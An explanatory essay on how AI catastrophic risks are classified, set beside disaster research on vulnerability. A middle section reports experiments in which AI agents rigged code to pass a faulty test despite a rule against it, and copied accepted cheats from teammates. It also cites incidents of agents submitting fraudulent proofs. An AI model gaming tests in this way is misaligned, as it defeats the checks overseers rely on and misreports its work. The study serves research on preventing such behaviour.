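In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that people should stop using this pair of terms, at least without caveats. He says both words give a false picture of existential risk (or "x-risk"), meaning threats such as human extinction. "Accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, so it excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Many people would, however, accept some extra chance of destroying it for a large personal benefit. They don't intend a catastrophe, but they couldn't honestly claim to be surprised by one. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI is structural in this way, and compares it to climate change.

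Several AI researchers objected in the comments under the post. Steven Byrnes needed a way to tell the public that an AI system could kill everyone even if the people who switched it on didn't want it to. In his experience, newcomers assume that any talk of extinction is about someone causing it on purpose, and they keep assuming this however often he corrects them. Krueger accepted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had probably been right to simplify for this reason, but added that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

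Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper on AGI safety, thought Krueger had the connotations of "accident" and "structural" backwards. When a company's product is involved, "accident" often invites blame. People speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that "accident" leads people to ask only for more careful developers and to overlook the incentives that make developers careless.

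Rob Bensinger defended the concepts more than the words. He found it very natural to distinguish terrible things that an AI system's developers intended it to do from those they didn't. If a would-be dictator's AI escaped control, he would count that as an accident, since it hardly matters what someone wanted to do with a system they cannot steer. He objected to the word "accident" because it sounds minor, more like breaking a plate than destroying a universe. He also doubted that "recklessness" would be better, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

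Much of this disagreement is about the word "accident", and Byrnes does need a short way to say "nobody wanted this". But Krueger later clarified that his main complaint was about treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options, and Byrnes came to agree with him on that. Byrnes's example was a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would call it neither an accident nor misuse, because the generals wanted to win and the systems did what the generals asked.

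The word "structural" is also ambiguous. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an earlier forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, distinguishes structure as a perspective from structure as a category. Anyone can take a structural perspective on any risk, including plain misuse, by asking which incentives made it more likely. Because that perspective applies to every risk, it can't be used to work out what share of AI risk is structural. Krueger's claim about most existential risk therefore depends on the category, which has vague borders. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also connects the two senses, treating misuse and system failures as products of a larger social and technical system.

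In a later comment under the "Clarifications" post, one of its authors, by then less attached to the categories, wrote that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by whichever was "mostly" responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. The Uber case supports this, since it involved a distracted operator, software with no provision for jaywalkers, and a company in a hurry.

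Another comment in the thread points to a five-grade scale from law: harm that someone intends, knows will follow, knows might follow (recklessness), should have known might follow (negligence), or could not have been expected to foresee. "Misuse" and "accident", as Krueger uses the terms, cover only the two ends of this scale, so they leave out his self-interested developer, who knowingly accepts some chance of catastrophe and falls in the middle.

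### Sorting by accountability

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) propose a scheme that includes harms between misuse and accident. They sort harms to whole societies by who was accountable for creating the technology and what those people expected. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who draw trees of yes-or-no questions to make sure they have covered every way a machine can fail. An analyst asks the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

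| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs crash the market together |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot spreads until half of young adults use it, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
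| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant gets more use by making people anxious about offending each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product although staff warn that it may be harming users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Someone builds a drone to carry explosives |

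If every answer is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation. This type covers a case that DeepMind's definitions leave out, in which a state trains its own system to track down dissidents. Type 4 is close to what Krueger had in mind. The email assistant would probably count as misalignment in DeepMind's scheme, but here the label depends on whether the company's managers know what it is doing. If they found out and kept it, the case would move from Type 3 to Type 4 without any change in the software. The remedy would also change, from better measures of whether users benefit to outside audits and regulation.

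Critch and Russell's taxonomy covers every case because each of its questions has only two answers. They put little weight on this, pointing out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as exhaustive and of no use. They think a taxonomy is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful measures, and theirs does draw attention to harms from many systems interacting.

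The scheme's weakness is that its questions are about creators. If a criminal steals a well-meaning company's model, the tree as written classifies the harm as Type 2, 3 or 4, since the company didn't intend it. But Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 includes people who modify someone else's system, so they presumably meant to cover the thief. Using the tree also requires knowing what creators expected, which companies facing a lawsuit have good reason not to disclose.

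### Describing a risk on several dimensions

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Ze Shen Chin describes each of six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions instead of giving it a single label, then traces a path from hazard to event to consequence. The dimensions help identify general measures, and the path shows where someone could intervene in a particular scenario.

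Both schemes discuss the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, so it is a fair case for comparing them. In less than half an hour, US share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value, and then rebounded. Critch and Russell class it as Type 1 because the trading programs came from many companies and no single one was accountable for the result. Chin uses it as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control over AI, because trading had shifted to algorithms over years and the market then collapsed within minutes. The table applies the seven dimensions to the crash, beside Chin's entries for the broader risk of gradual loss of control.

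| Dimension | What it records | The flash crash | Gradual loss of control (Chin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone meant the harm | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether systems succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted | Probably competent, since each program was there to trade fast | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Several | Several |
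| Linearity | A simple chain, or feedback and cascades | Non-linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether harm stays with those involved or spills over | Spills over to ordinary shareholders | Stays with those involved |
| Order | Direct effect, or a consequence of one | Direct | Direct |

The path would run from a market full of fast automated traders (the hazard), through a very large sell order that set off more selling (the event), to the collapse in prices (the consequence). A regulator could slow automated trading, limit the size of orders or halt the market when prices fall too fast.

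This is more informative than "Type 1", and it makes disagreements easier to locate. For instance, Chin's entry for reach looks odd, because people who had never chosen to use AI would lose their autonomy along with everyone else. The path also shows that a particular trader set off the crash, which the Type 1 label hides. US investigators traced the crash to one large order. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, that order started the avalanche, but years of automation had made the slope steep, and banning the trader would not have changed that.

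The drawback of seven entries is that they don't show who should handle a risk. A company can assign "misuse" to a team, but it would struggle to assign "unintentional, several agents, non-linear". For non-linear risks, Chin mostly recommends methods, such as a form of hazard analysis that looks at how the parts of a system interact, plus regulation that accounts for dependencies.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

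Until recently, most evidence for harm that does not come from any single AI system was historical or hypothetical. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for such harm directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Most agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and later experiments repeated the key conditions on other models.

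Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code aimed at particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass.

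Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. In a follow-up, Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

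When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

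Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted.

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted a single cheater in each, and showed every agent the latest code of six neighbours. The submissions were not labelled. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment without networks, Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation. They cheated on it 70% of the time if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of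 the time if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

DeepMind's scheme would reasonably call each of these agents misaligned, because each had the rule in its instructions and broke it. But a developer using that label would test the model, and if they tested it alone, they would see it cheating 7% of the time instead of 94%. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases. Much of the difference came from what the agents could see of one another's work.

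The individual model still mattered in the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company could avoid much of the problem, at least on this task, by choosing a different model. It could also require code to pass hidden tests before accepting it, as Vaid suggests. The spread of cheating was structural from the point of view of any one agent, but whoever ran the team could have prevented much of it alone. Similarly, Uber alone could have prevented much of what was structural from its operators' point of view.

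Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in real work. There are signs that it does. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found fraudulent mathematical proofs in a shared library, where the platform automatically filed every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also reports unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm, but cautions that the agents that came across the bad example may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because he decided what each agent saw.

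### Structure is not vulnerability

Adding "structural" as a fourth category, as DeepMind's scheme does, makes the list of causes more complete, but the list still omits the vulnerability of the people and institutions that hazards affect. Structure, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word, explains only why hazards arise and how they spread.

The race to build self-driving cars may explain why a car with its best emergency brake disabled was on the road in Tempe that night, but it does not explain why Herzberg was crossing in the dark, where there was no crosswalk, as a car approached at 45 mph. The NTSB records that she had no home address and that her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. Those facts would have put her in danger from any inattentive driver, including one in an ordinary car. Someone who wanted to protect people like her might start with the crossing,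 the lighting, or housing and drug treatment, none of which appears on a list of pressures on AI developers.

The newer schemes have the same gap. Critch and Russell ask what the creators expected and intended, but not who would be harmed or how badly. Chin quotes a definition of risk modelling that lists vulnerability among the factors to assess, but none of the seven dimensions covers it. A cyberattack on the power grid could therefore have the same entry for a country whose hospitals have a week of generator fuel as for one whose hospitals would lose power within an hour.

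Structure and vulnerability can share a cause. Pressure to cut costs might lead a software company to skip safety tests and a hospital to go without a backup system. The remedies still differ, because a rule requiring the company to test its product would not give the hospital a backup, and a backup would also help the hospital through failures unrelated to the company.

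## How disaster researchers explain disasters by vulnerability

People who studied earthquakes, droughts and storms developed the idea that a missing backup can be as much a cause of a disaster as the failure that exposes it. According to Faas's *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective*, many researchers assumed until the mid-1970s that disasters were essentially accidents of nature. On that assumption, it was just bad luck that disasters did so much more harm in poor countries.

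In a 1976 *Nature* article, *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner concluded that disasters were becoming more frequent because people had become more vulnerable. Records covering about 50 years showed the increase, with the heaviest loss of life in poor countries, and the geographers saw no change in geology or climate that could explain it. They argued that planners should treat vulnerability as the real cause of disasters.

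An argument by elimination like this is weak if it leaves out rival explanations. Population growth puts more people in the path of the same storm without making any one of them more vulnerable. Reporting has improved, and a government that wants foreign aid has a reason to declare a disaster. Wisner made a similar argument in 2003 with Blaikie and two other co-authors in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from their book *At Risk*. They accepted that reporting and aid explained some of the rise but thought it was too rapid for these explanations alone. They also relied on a consensus that natural hazards had not become more common in recent decades. Climate change has made that claim much harder to defend for heatwaves and heavy rain.

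In *Interpretations of Calamity From the Viewpoint of Human Ecology*, a collection he edited, Hewitt (1983) criticised what he saw as the dominant view of natural hazards, that a disaster is a break from normal life. Some researchers who held this view thought people suffered repeated losses because they understood too little about nature and so rebuilt on the ruins left by the last flood. They expected modernisation to make everyone safer in time. Hewitt objected that this view set disasters apart in an "archipelago" of special events, when the ordinary conditions of people's lives had largely determined who would suffer.

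The evidence in *Interpretations of Calamity* is mostly rural. It covers wheat yields in the Soviet Union and Canada, the history of underdevelopment in Ireland, and drought in southern Africa, the Sahel and the American Great Plains. Drought is useful for studying vulnerability because researchers can compare how a lack of rain affects very different societies. Case studies can show that the effects differ, but they are weaker evidence of how much vulnerability matters in general.

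### The account in *At Risk*

In *At Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues (2003) developed these ideas into a theory. They define vulnerability as the features of people and their situation that affect how well they can "anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. Recovery matters as much as survival in this definition. For example, a farmer who survives a flood but loses his only ox is more vulnerable to the next one.

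*At Risk* applies the word "vulnerable" only to people. It may call a building unsafe, an economy fragile or a slope hazardous. This usage is narrower than the UN's, and the second edition no longer tries to persuade others to adopt it.

They also distinguish vulnerability from poverty, though the two often go together. Heavy rain can wash away houses in the wealthy canyons of Los Angeles and the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro. But an executive in Topanga Canyon chose to live there for the view, can pay for better engineering and probably has insurance. A family in a Rio slum lives on the slope because it is as close as they can get to work, and their clothes, tools and savings may all be in the house. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts, where commuting would have taken a large share of their income.

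Wisner and colleagues summarise the relationship in what they call a "pseudo-equation":

R = H × V

R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V vulnerability. If either H or V is zero, there is no disaster. PreventionWeb's formula has a separate term for exposure, but here exposure is included in the other terms, which cover the people in the hazard's path when it arrives, each with some degree of vulnerability to it. One reason not to separate exposure and vulnerability too sharply, according to Faas, is that people often live in exposed places because they cannot afford safer ones. The drawback of combining them is that a single V does not distinguish between moving people off a flood plain and helping them withstand the flood.

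### The pressure and release model

The pressure and release model is meant to explain where vulnerability comes from, which the equation does not. *Access to resources and coping in adversity*, another chapter of the book, describes the model as a "chain of causation" that runs from root causes, through dynamic pressures, to unsafe conditions. The chain puts pressure on people from one side, and the hazard does so from the other. "Release" means easing the pressure, usually by reducing vulnerability somewhere along the chain.

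The book's account of the 1976 earthquake in Guatemala shows how this works. Slum dwellers in Guatemala City and Mayan people in poor towns and villages had the highest death rates. Middle-class homes were better protected and stood on safer sites. The pattern was so plain that a journalist called the earthquake a "class-quake". The table divides the case into the model's steps and adds measures that could relieve the pressure at each one.

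| Step | What it covers | Guatemala, 1976 | Possible relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root causes | Who holds power, land and wealth, and the beliefs that justify this | A long history of political violence and injustice | Land reform and political rights |
| Dynamic pressures | Processes that turn root causes into local dangers, such as war, debt or rapid urban growth | Poor families crowd into city slums, and many Mayan towns remain poor | Affordable homes on safer ground |
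| Unsafe conditions | How and where particular people live when the hazard arrives | Flimsy houses on steep slopes, and few resources for recovery | Stronger houses and enforced building codes |
| Hazard | The event itself | The ground shakes | None, since nobody can prevent an earthquake |

The steps rest on different kinds of evidence. The difference in death rates between rich and poor neighbourhoods is fairly direct evidence that unsafe conditions mattered. The link from Guatemala's political history to those conditions is a historical argument, which a single earthquake cannot test. But it is plausible, and events after the earthquake fit it. In the civil war, soldiers forced hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements, while others fled to remote mountains or to camps in Mexico. Many ended up in dangerous places, exposed to further hazards.

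### Why neighbours fare differently

Two families on the same slope, with the same history, may still fare very differently in an earthquake. Wisner and colleagues explain such differences with their access model, which starts with what a household can draw on in normal times, including land, tools, income, information, legal rights and relatives. A hazard destroys some of these and puts others out of reach. What remains determines how well the household recovers, and the household then faces the next hazard with whatever it has rebuilt.

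The new grain varieties of the Green Revolution, for example, raised harvests but also changed people's access to resources. Many landless workers lost the use of common land that had helped to feed them, and came to depend on farm wages to buy food. If a flood no deeper than earlier ones then stops farm work for a season, the landowner loses a crop, but the worker may have nothing to eat.

Access can improve in one way while getting worse in another. A new road may bring food to a village during a drought and let a mobile clinic reach its children. It may also take the young men to jobs in the city, leaving nobody to maintain the terraces that hold the soil or repair houses so they can withstand an earthquake.

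Even the household can be too large a unit of analysis. The book cites a study of the 1949 famine in Malawi in which women's songs and stories gave a very different history from the men's. The women stressed how often men had abandoned them, leaving them to care for starving children. A record of only what each household owned at the start would have missed this.

### Three meanings of "inseparable"

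Disaster researchers often say that hazard and vulnerability are inseparable. They may mean that a disaster requires both, that society helps to produce hazards as well as vulnerability, or that neither word can be defined without the other. Only the claim about definitions would rule out classifying hazards separately.

*At Risk* argues that a disaster requires both a natural hazard and a vulnerable population. Terry Cannon, a co-author of the book, later described natural hazards as "trigger events" that act on such a population, according to *Social Production of Disasters and Disaster Social Constructs* (2018).

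Lake Nyos in Cameroon is a hard case for the claim that every disaster requires both a hazard and vulnerability. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide bubbled up from the lake and killed 1,700 people in the surrounding villages as they slept. It was a rich farming area, and Wisner and colleagues acknowledge that the gas killed rich and poor alike. Strictly speaking, the claim survives, because anyone who breathes is vulnerable to carbon dioxide. But that kind of vulnerability doesn't explain who died. Engineers later controlled the hazard by putting pipes into the lake to release the gas safely. Even if every disaster requires both factors, one may be more useful than the other for explaining it or preventing the next one.

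Classifying hazards separately is compatible with this view. *At Risk* itself has separate chapters on floods, coastal storms, and earthquakes and volcanoes. It admits that this may look like a contradiction, but explains that many of its readers deal with one kind of hazard. Similarly, *Risk awareness and assessment* describes risk as rooted in vulnerability, yet breaks down deaths by type of disaster and by countries' income.

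**Society helps to produce the hazard.** In *Unnatural hazards*, Kelman and Golding point out that river engineering changes the depth and speed of floods, land use affects how wildfires burn, and human-caused climate change affects all weather. In *Understanding and Addressing Disaster Risk*, Wisner, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues argue that people change their environment in ways that make nature potentially harmful. Faas quotes the anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith, who calls a society and the destructive agent "mutually constitutive" but still counts them as two factors.

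Before heavy rain led to a mudslide in Algiers in 2001, for example, the authorities had cut and burned the forest above the city and blocked its storm drains to deny terrorists a hiding place. This made the hazard itself worse, apart from anything the authorities did to the people living below.

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines is a counterexample. It erupted in 1991 after about 600 years of dormancy, and people did nothing to cause it. Kelman and Golding could reply that people decide whether to strengthen roofs against falling ash or evacuate the area. They reason similarly about asteroids, attributing the danger partly to our failure to prepare ways of deflecting them. But failing to stop an asteroid is not the same as producing one. By that standard, society would produce every hazard it could in principle prevent.

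The claim is therefore true of many floods and fires but not of every hazard. Kelman and Golding themselves make exceptions for phenomena such as ice ages and gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space). Hazards can still be classified, but the claim is a good reason to record how far people contributed to each one, and to be suspicious of a scheme that begins by dividing hazards into natural and man-made.

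**Hazard and vulnerability may be impossible to define separately.** Kelman and Golding raise the possibility, mostly in questions and with a "perhaps", that a hazard exists only in relation to vulnerability, and that researchers may not need the concept of a hazard at all. An earthquake cannot harm people who are not vulnerable to it, so for them it is just an earthquake. *At Risk*, in turn, defines vulnerability in relation to a hazard. Anyone who applied both definitions strictly could not begin by listing hazards, because nothing would count as a hazard until they had specified whom it could hurt.

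Kelman and Golding are right that the word "hazard" implies something that could be harmed, much as "poison" implies a living thing that could be poisoned. But chemists can still classify poisons by their structure without knowing who might swallow them, and seismologists can measure an earthquake under an empty desert.

Dropping hazards altogether would also make vulnerability harder to describe. A house with heavy masonry walls may protect a family from a hurricane but bury them in an earthquake, so an analyst can't say how vulnerable the family is without knowing the hazard. A study of vulnerability therefore needs a list of hazards, even if it is not the best place to start.

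### Objections within disaster research

Like PreventionWeb's formula, the equation in *At Risk* cannot be calculated as written, and its authors concede as much by calling it a "pseudo-equation". It can become a real calculation if V means something much narrower. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, would reach 500 houses and would destroy 40% of them:

0.01 × 500 × 0.4 = 2 houses a year, on average

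If builders strengthened the houses so that the flood would destroy only 10% of them, the expected loss would fall to half a house a year. This calculation is useful to an insurer, but it leaves out much of what Wisner and colleagues mean by vulnerability. Two families who lost their houses would count the same, even if one had generous relatives and the other had none.

Even counting the people exposed can be difficult. About 21,000 people lived in the official high-risk zone around Tungurahua, a volcano in Ecuador, when it erupted in 1999. Faas notes that the count can rise to 650,000 if it includes people exposed to falling ash and rocks thrown out by larger eruptions. Researchers have also built vulnerability indices from census data, with mixed results.

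Another objection is that the theory is circular. Neil Middleton and Phil O'Keefe, the latter a co-author of the 1976 article, complained in 1998 that *At Risk* explained vulnerability by poverty and a lack of resources, and then explained those by vulnerability. Wisner and colleagues answer that a vicious circle is not a tautology. The claim that a disaster can make poor people poorer, and so more vulnerable to the next one, is about the world and could be false. This answer works as long as researchers assess vulnerability before the disaster, or at least independently of it, but not if they call people vulnerable because those people died.

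### "Vulnerable" as a label

Historian Greg Bankoff argued in 2001 that "vulnerable" was the latest in a series of Western labels for poorer countries. In Faas's account, Westerners had first described these regions as disease-ridden and then as impoverished, and outsiders used each description to justify stepping in to cure them. Calling the same places disaster-prone continued the pattern, and people there sometimes came to see themselves that way too.

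Labels have practical effects, so Wisner and colleagues are too quick to set aside Bankoff's view, which they call accurate but difficult to use in preventing disasters. After Tungurahua erupted again in 2006, the government became reluctant to pay for infrastructure in the "risk zone", and private lenders regularly refused credit to people who lived and worked there. Many residents therefore campaigned against the label, but the same people used it when dealing with charities, which wanted to help those affected by the disaster.

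The episode also counts against the related fear that the word turns people into passive victims. Residents of Tungurahua experimented with new crops and animals to cope with the ash. Many who had moved to resettlement housing understood the danger but kept going back to farm their old land, because they had to make a living and the new settlements had no farmland. Wisner and colleagues accept that earlier work, including some of their own, paid too little attention to people's capacity to cope.

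Bankoff still treated vulnerability as real. In later work on the Philippines, he traced how urban growth, settlement along riverbanks and rubbish in drainage canals had helped create the conditions for disasters. Non-Western rulers have also contributed to vulnerability. In Taiwan, researchers studying the Rukai people of Wutai after Typhoon Morakot found that a succession of rulers, including the Dutch, the Qing dynasty and Japan, had helped push indigenous people out of decisions about their own recovery. It is safer to describe vulnerability by naming the particular rulers, roads and lenders involved than by applying the label to half the world.

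Cannon (2008), in *Vulnerability, "innocent" disasters and the imperative of cultural understanding*, warns of almost the opposite danger, that the concept of vulnerability is losing its meaning as people separate it from the political and economic processes that make some groups vulnerable. An agency can then tick a box for "elderly" or "female" without asking what puts those people at risk. Near Los Angeles, one study found many young immigrant single mothers living two miles from the mansions of Rancho Palos Verdes, close to a port and refineries and on ground where an earthquake would shake harder. The "female" box would not distinguish these mothers from the women in the mansions.

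### How far back to go

Anyone who looks for root causes also has to decide how far back to go. Wisner and colleagues trace a root cause of Mexico City's danger to 1521, when the Spanish decided to build on a drained lake bed. Faas links the 2010 earthquake disaster in Haiti to plantation slavery and to the country's isolation after its revolution of 1804. Going back even further would produce an explanation of little use to a city engineer.

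Some critics think that a focus on root causes distracts from modest public safety measures that save lives, and one complained that work of this kind could amount to a call for social revolution. Middleton and O'Keefe, by contrast, thought *At Risk* too timid about politics. *At Risk* responds that its purpose is to show, step by step, how remote causes lead to particular unsafe conditions. *Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN)*, by Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues (2016), has since given researchers a guide to searching for root causes.

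That reply suggests a workable limit on how far back to trace causes. An earlier cause is worth including if it explains why one group is in more danger than another, and if something it left behind can still be changed. Nobody can reverse the decision of 1521, but a city can control what people build on the lake bed. In Haiti, a recent cause may be more useful than one from the eighteenth century, because a government can do more about where a capital grows. The population of Port-au-Prince grew from 736,000 in 1986 to about three million two decades later, which some scholars attribute to economic policy.

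### Technological hazards

*At Risk* leaves out technological disasters such as the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the 1984 gas leak at a chemical factory in Bhopal, India. Wisner and colleagues say that vulnerability assessment is relevant to these too. They left them out because they wrote the book to argue against people who blame disasters on nature, and nobody blames nature for accidents like Bhopal.

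They exclude nuclear war on similar grounds, because humans produce it directly. They also say little about the largest pandemics. They treat the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919 partly as illustrations of the limits of the vulnerability approach, because these pandemics apparently killed with little distinction between social groups.

Leaving out technology made sense for their argument, but it does not show that vulnerability matters less in a factory disaster. The pressures that push poor families onto dangerous hillsides had also led squatters to settle densely around the Bhopal plant. The pressure and release model lacks an equally detailed chain of causes for the hazard itself. An earthquake doesn't require one, because no manager could have prevented it. At Bhopal, an investigator would have to explain both why so many people lived beside the plant and why it leaked.

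## What disaster records show about vulnerability and hazard control

If vulnerability explains much about disasters, similar hazards should kill far more people in some societies than in others. Deaths should also fall when people become less vulnerable, even if the hazards continue. Records of earthquakes, storms and floods fit both predictions fairly well. But the records are weaker evidence than they look, because no two hazards are quite alike and death counts are not very reliable.

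### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 wrecked Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti, and killed at least tens of thousands of people. Less than seven weeks later, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck Chile and killed a little over 500. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy:

10^(1.5 × (8.8 − 7.0)) ≈ 500

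| | Haiti | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 13 km | 25 to 35 km |
| Epicentre | 25 km from Port-au-Prince | Offshore, about 105 km from Concepción |
| Local time | Late afternoon | Middle of the night |
| Building codes | Missing or badly enforced | Comparable to California's |
| Deaths | Disputed, often put at 100,000 to 316,000 | A little over 500 |

Bad construction clearly killed many people in Haiti's 2010 earthquake. *Magnitude seven times two* (2010), in Disaster Prevention and Management, quotes the seismologist Roger Bilham, who found brittle steel, cement mixed with dirty or salty sand, and reinforcing rods that stopped at the joints between columns and floors, where an earthquake strains a building most. In Chile, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960 killed 1,655 people and left more than two million homeless. Officials then changed the building codes and raised the standards for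 concrete, according to ENR's *Chile's quake damage mitigated by past lessons*. Haiti had gone almost two and a half centuries without a major earthquake before 2010.

But the difference in energy exaggerates how much more shaking Chile's buildings had to withstand. In Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, a seismologist explains that giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations. Faster vibrations, at about one per second, are better at knocking down walls, but they are not necessarily stronger in a giant earthquake, which mostly shakes a larger area. Haiti's earthquake was also shallower and much closer to a capital city, according to EARTH Magazine's *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's*.

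An earthquake's effect on a building depends on how hard the ground beneath it shakes. FIU's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* lists the shaking as "severe" in Port-au-Prince and "extreme" in three towns nearer the fault. A proper test of building codes would compare well-built and badly built buildings that shook equally hard. Comparing Haiti and Chile doesn't control for shaking, wealth, emergency services, the time of day or the tsunami that caused many of Chile's deaths.

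Bilham's own comparison is fairer, because it holds magnitude constant. He calculated that Haiti's earthquake was more than twice as deadly as any earlier one of magnitude 7.0. That ratio depends on Haiti's death toll, which he had to take from early counts. Earthquake Tracker's *2010 Haiti Earthquake* gives a range of 100,000 to 316,000 and attributes it to disagreements about method and data collection. A 2011 draft report for the US aid agency gave a lower range, 46,000 to 85,000. Even the lowest of these figures is almost 90 times Chile's toll, so the contrast between the two countries holds despite the dispute. But with Haiti's toll this uncertain, any precise estimate of how many lives better buildings would have saved looks unwise.

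### Fifty years of cyclones in Bangladesh

Following one country over time removes some of these differences. Bangladesh is low-lying and crowded, and the Bay of Bengal funnels storm surges (water a storm pushes ashore) towards its coast. The table lists four of its worst known cyclones.

| Cyclone | Strength at landfall | Where it came ashore | Deaths in Bangladesh | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
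| Bhola, 1970 | Category 3 | East of the Sundarbans mangrove forest | 300,000 to 500,000 | One radar and 132 buildings with a shelter floor |
| Gorky, 1991 | Category 4 or 5 | Near Chittagong, in the east | About 140,000 | Widespread warnings, but few shelters |
| Sidr, 2007 | Category 4 | The Sundarbans, in the south-west | 3,406 to 4,234 | About 43,000 volunteers and some 1,500 to 2,400 usable shelters |
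| Amphan, 2020 | About category 2 | West Bengal, in India | 26 | 2.4 million people moved to 14,636 shelters |

Between 1970 and 2007, deaths fell by a factor of between 70 and 150, depending on the counts used, while the population more than doubled. The government and the Red Crescent set up a Cyclone Preparedness Programme after the 1970 disaster. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) describes how forecasters pass warnings to teams of 15 villagers, who go round one or two villages with megaphones and hand sirens. The teams also help people reach shelters and give first aid.

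Warnings alone were not enough in 1991. Most people heard that the cyclone was coming, but many distrusted the warning, feared burglars or had no shelter to go to, according to *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026). Flooding also left only two in five shelters usable. By 2020 there were far more shelters, and Living Deltas' *Cyclone Amphan in Bangladesh* describes officials and volunteers going door to door the day before the storm to urge people to move.

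This is probably the clearest case on record of deaths falling while the hazard remained, but the storms differed. Amphan weakened from category 5 at sea to about category 2 by landfall, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Amphan Batters India, Bangladesh*. It also came ashore in a different country from the 1970 storm. The difference between its 26 deaths and the 1970 toll is therefore weak evidence about the effect of shelters.

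Sidr and Gorky are a better match because both were very strong, but *Why relatively fewer people died?* (Paul, 2009) attributes part of the difference in deaths to how long the storm and its surge lasted, and to when and where Sidr came ashore. According to Weather Underground, Sidr's eye hit the Sundarbans, the world's largest mangrove forest, whereas the deadliest cyclones had tracked further east. Tariqul Islam, a geographer at the English university BGU, notes that every severe cyclone between 1991 and Amphan came ashore in the Sundarbans or further west. He expects a landfall on the central or eastern coast to kill more people. Bangladesh's new system has not yet been tested by another storm like Gorky.

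Comparing people in the same storm avoids much of this problem. In *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, Haque, Hashizume and colleagues cite evidence that death rates can be twice as high among people without access to sturdy shelter, and that households with radios had lower death rates. Radio owners were probably richer and may have had better houses, so radios may not explain the whole difference. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns on deaths.

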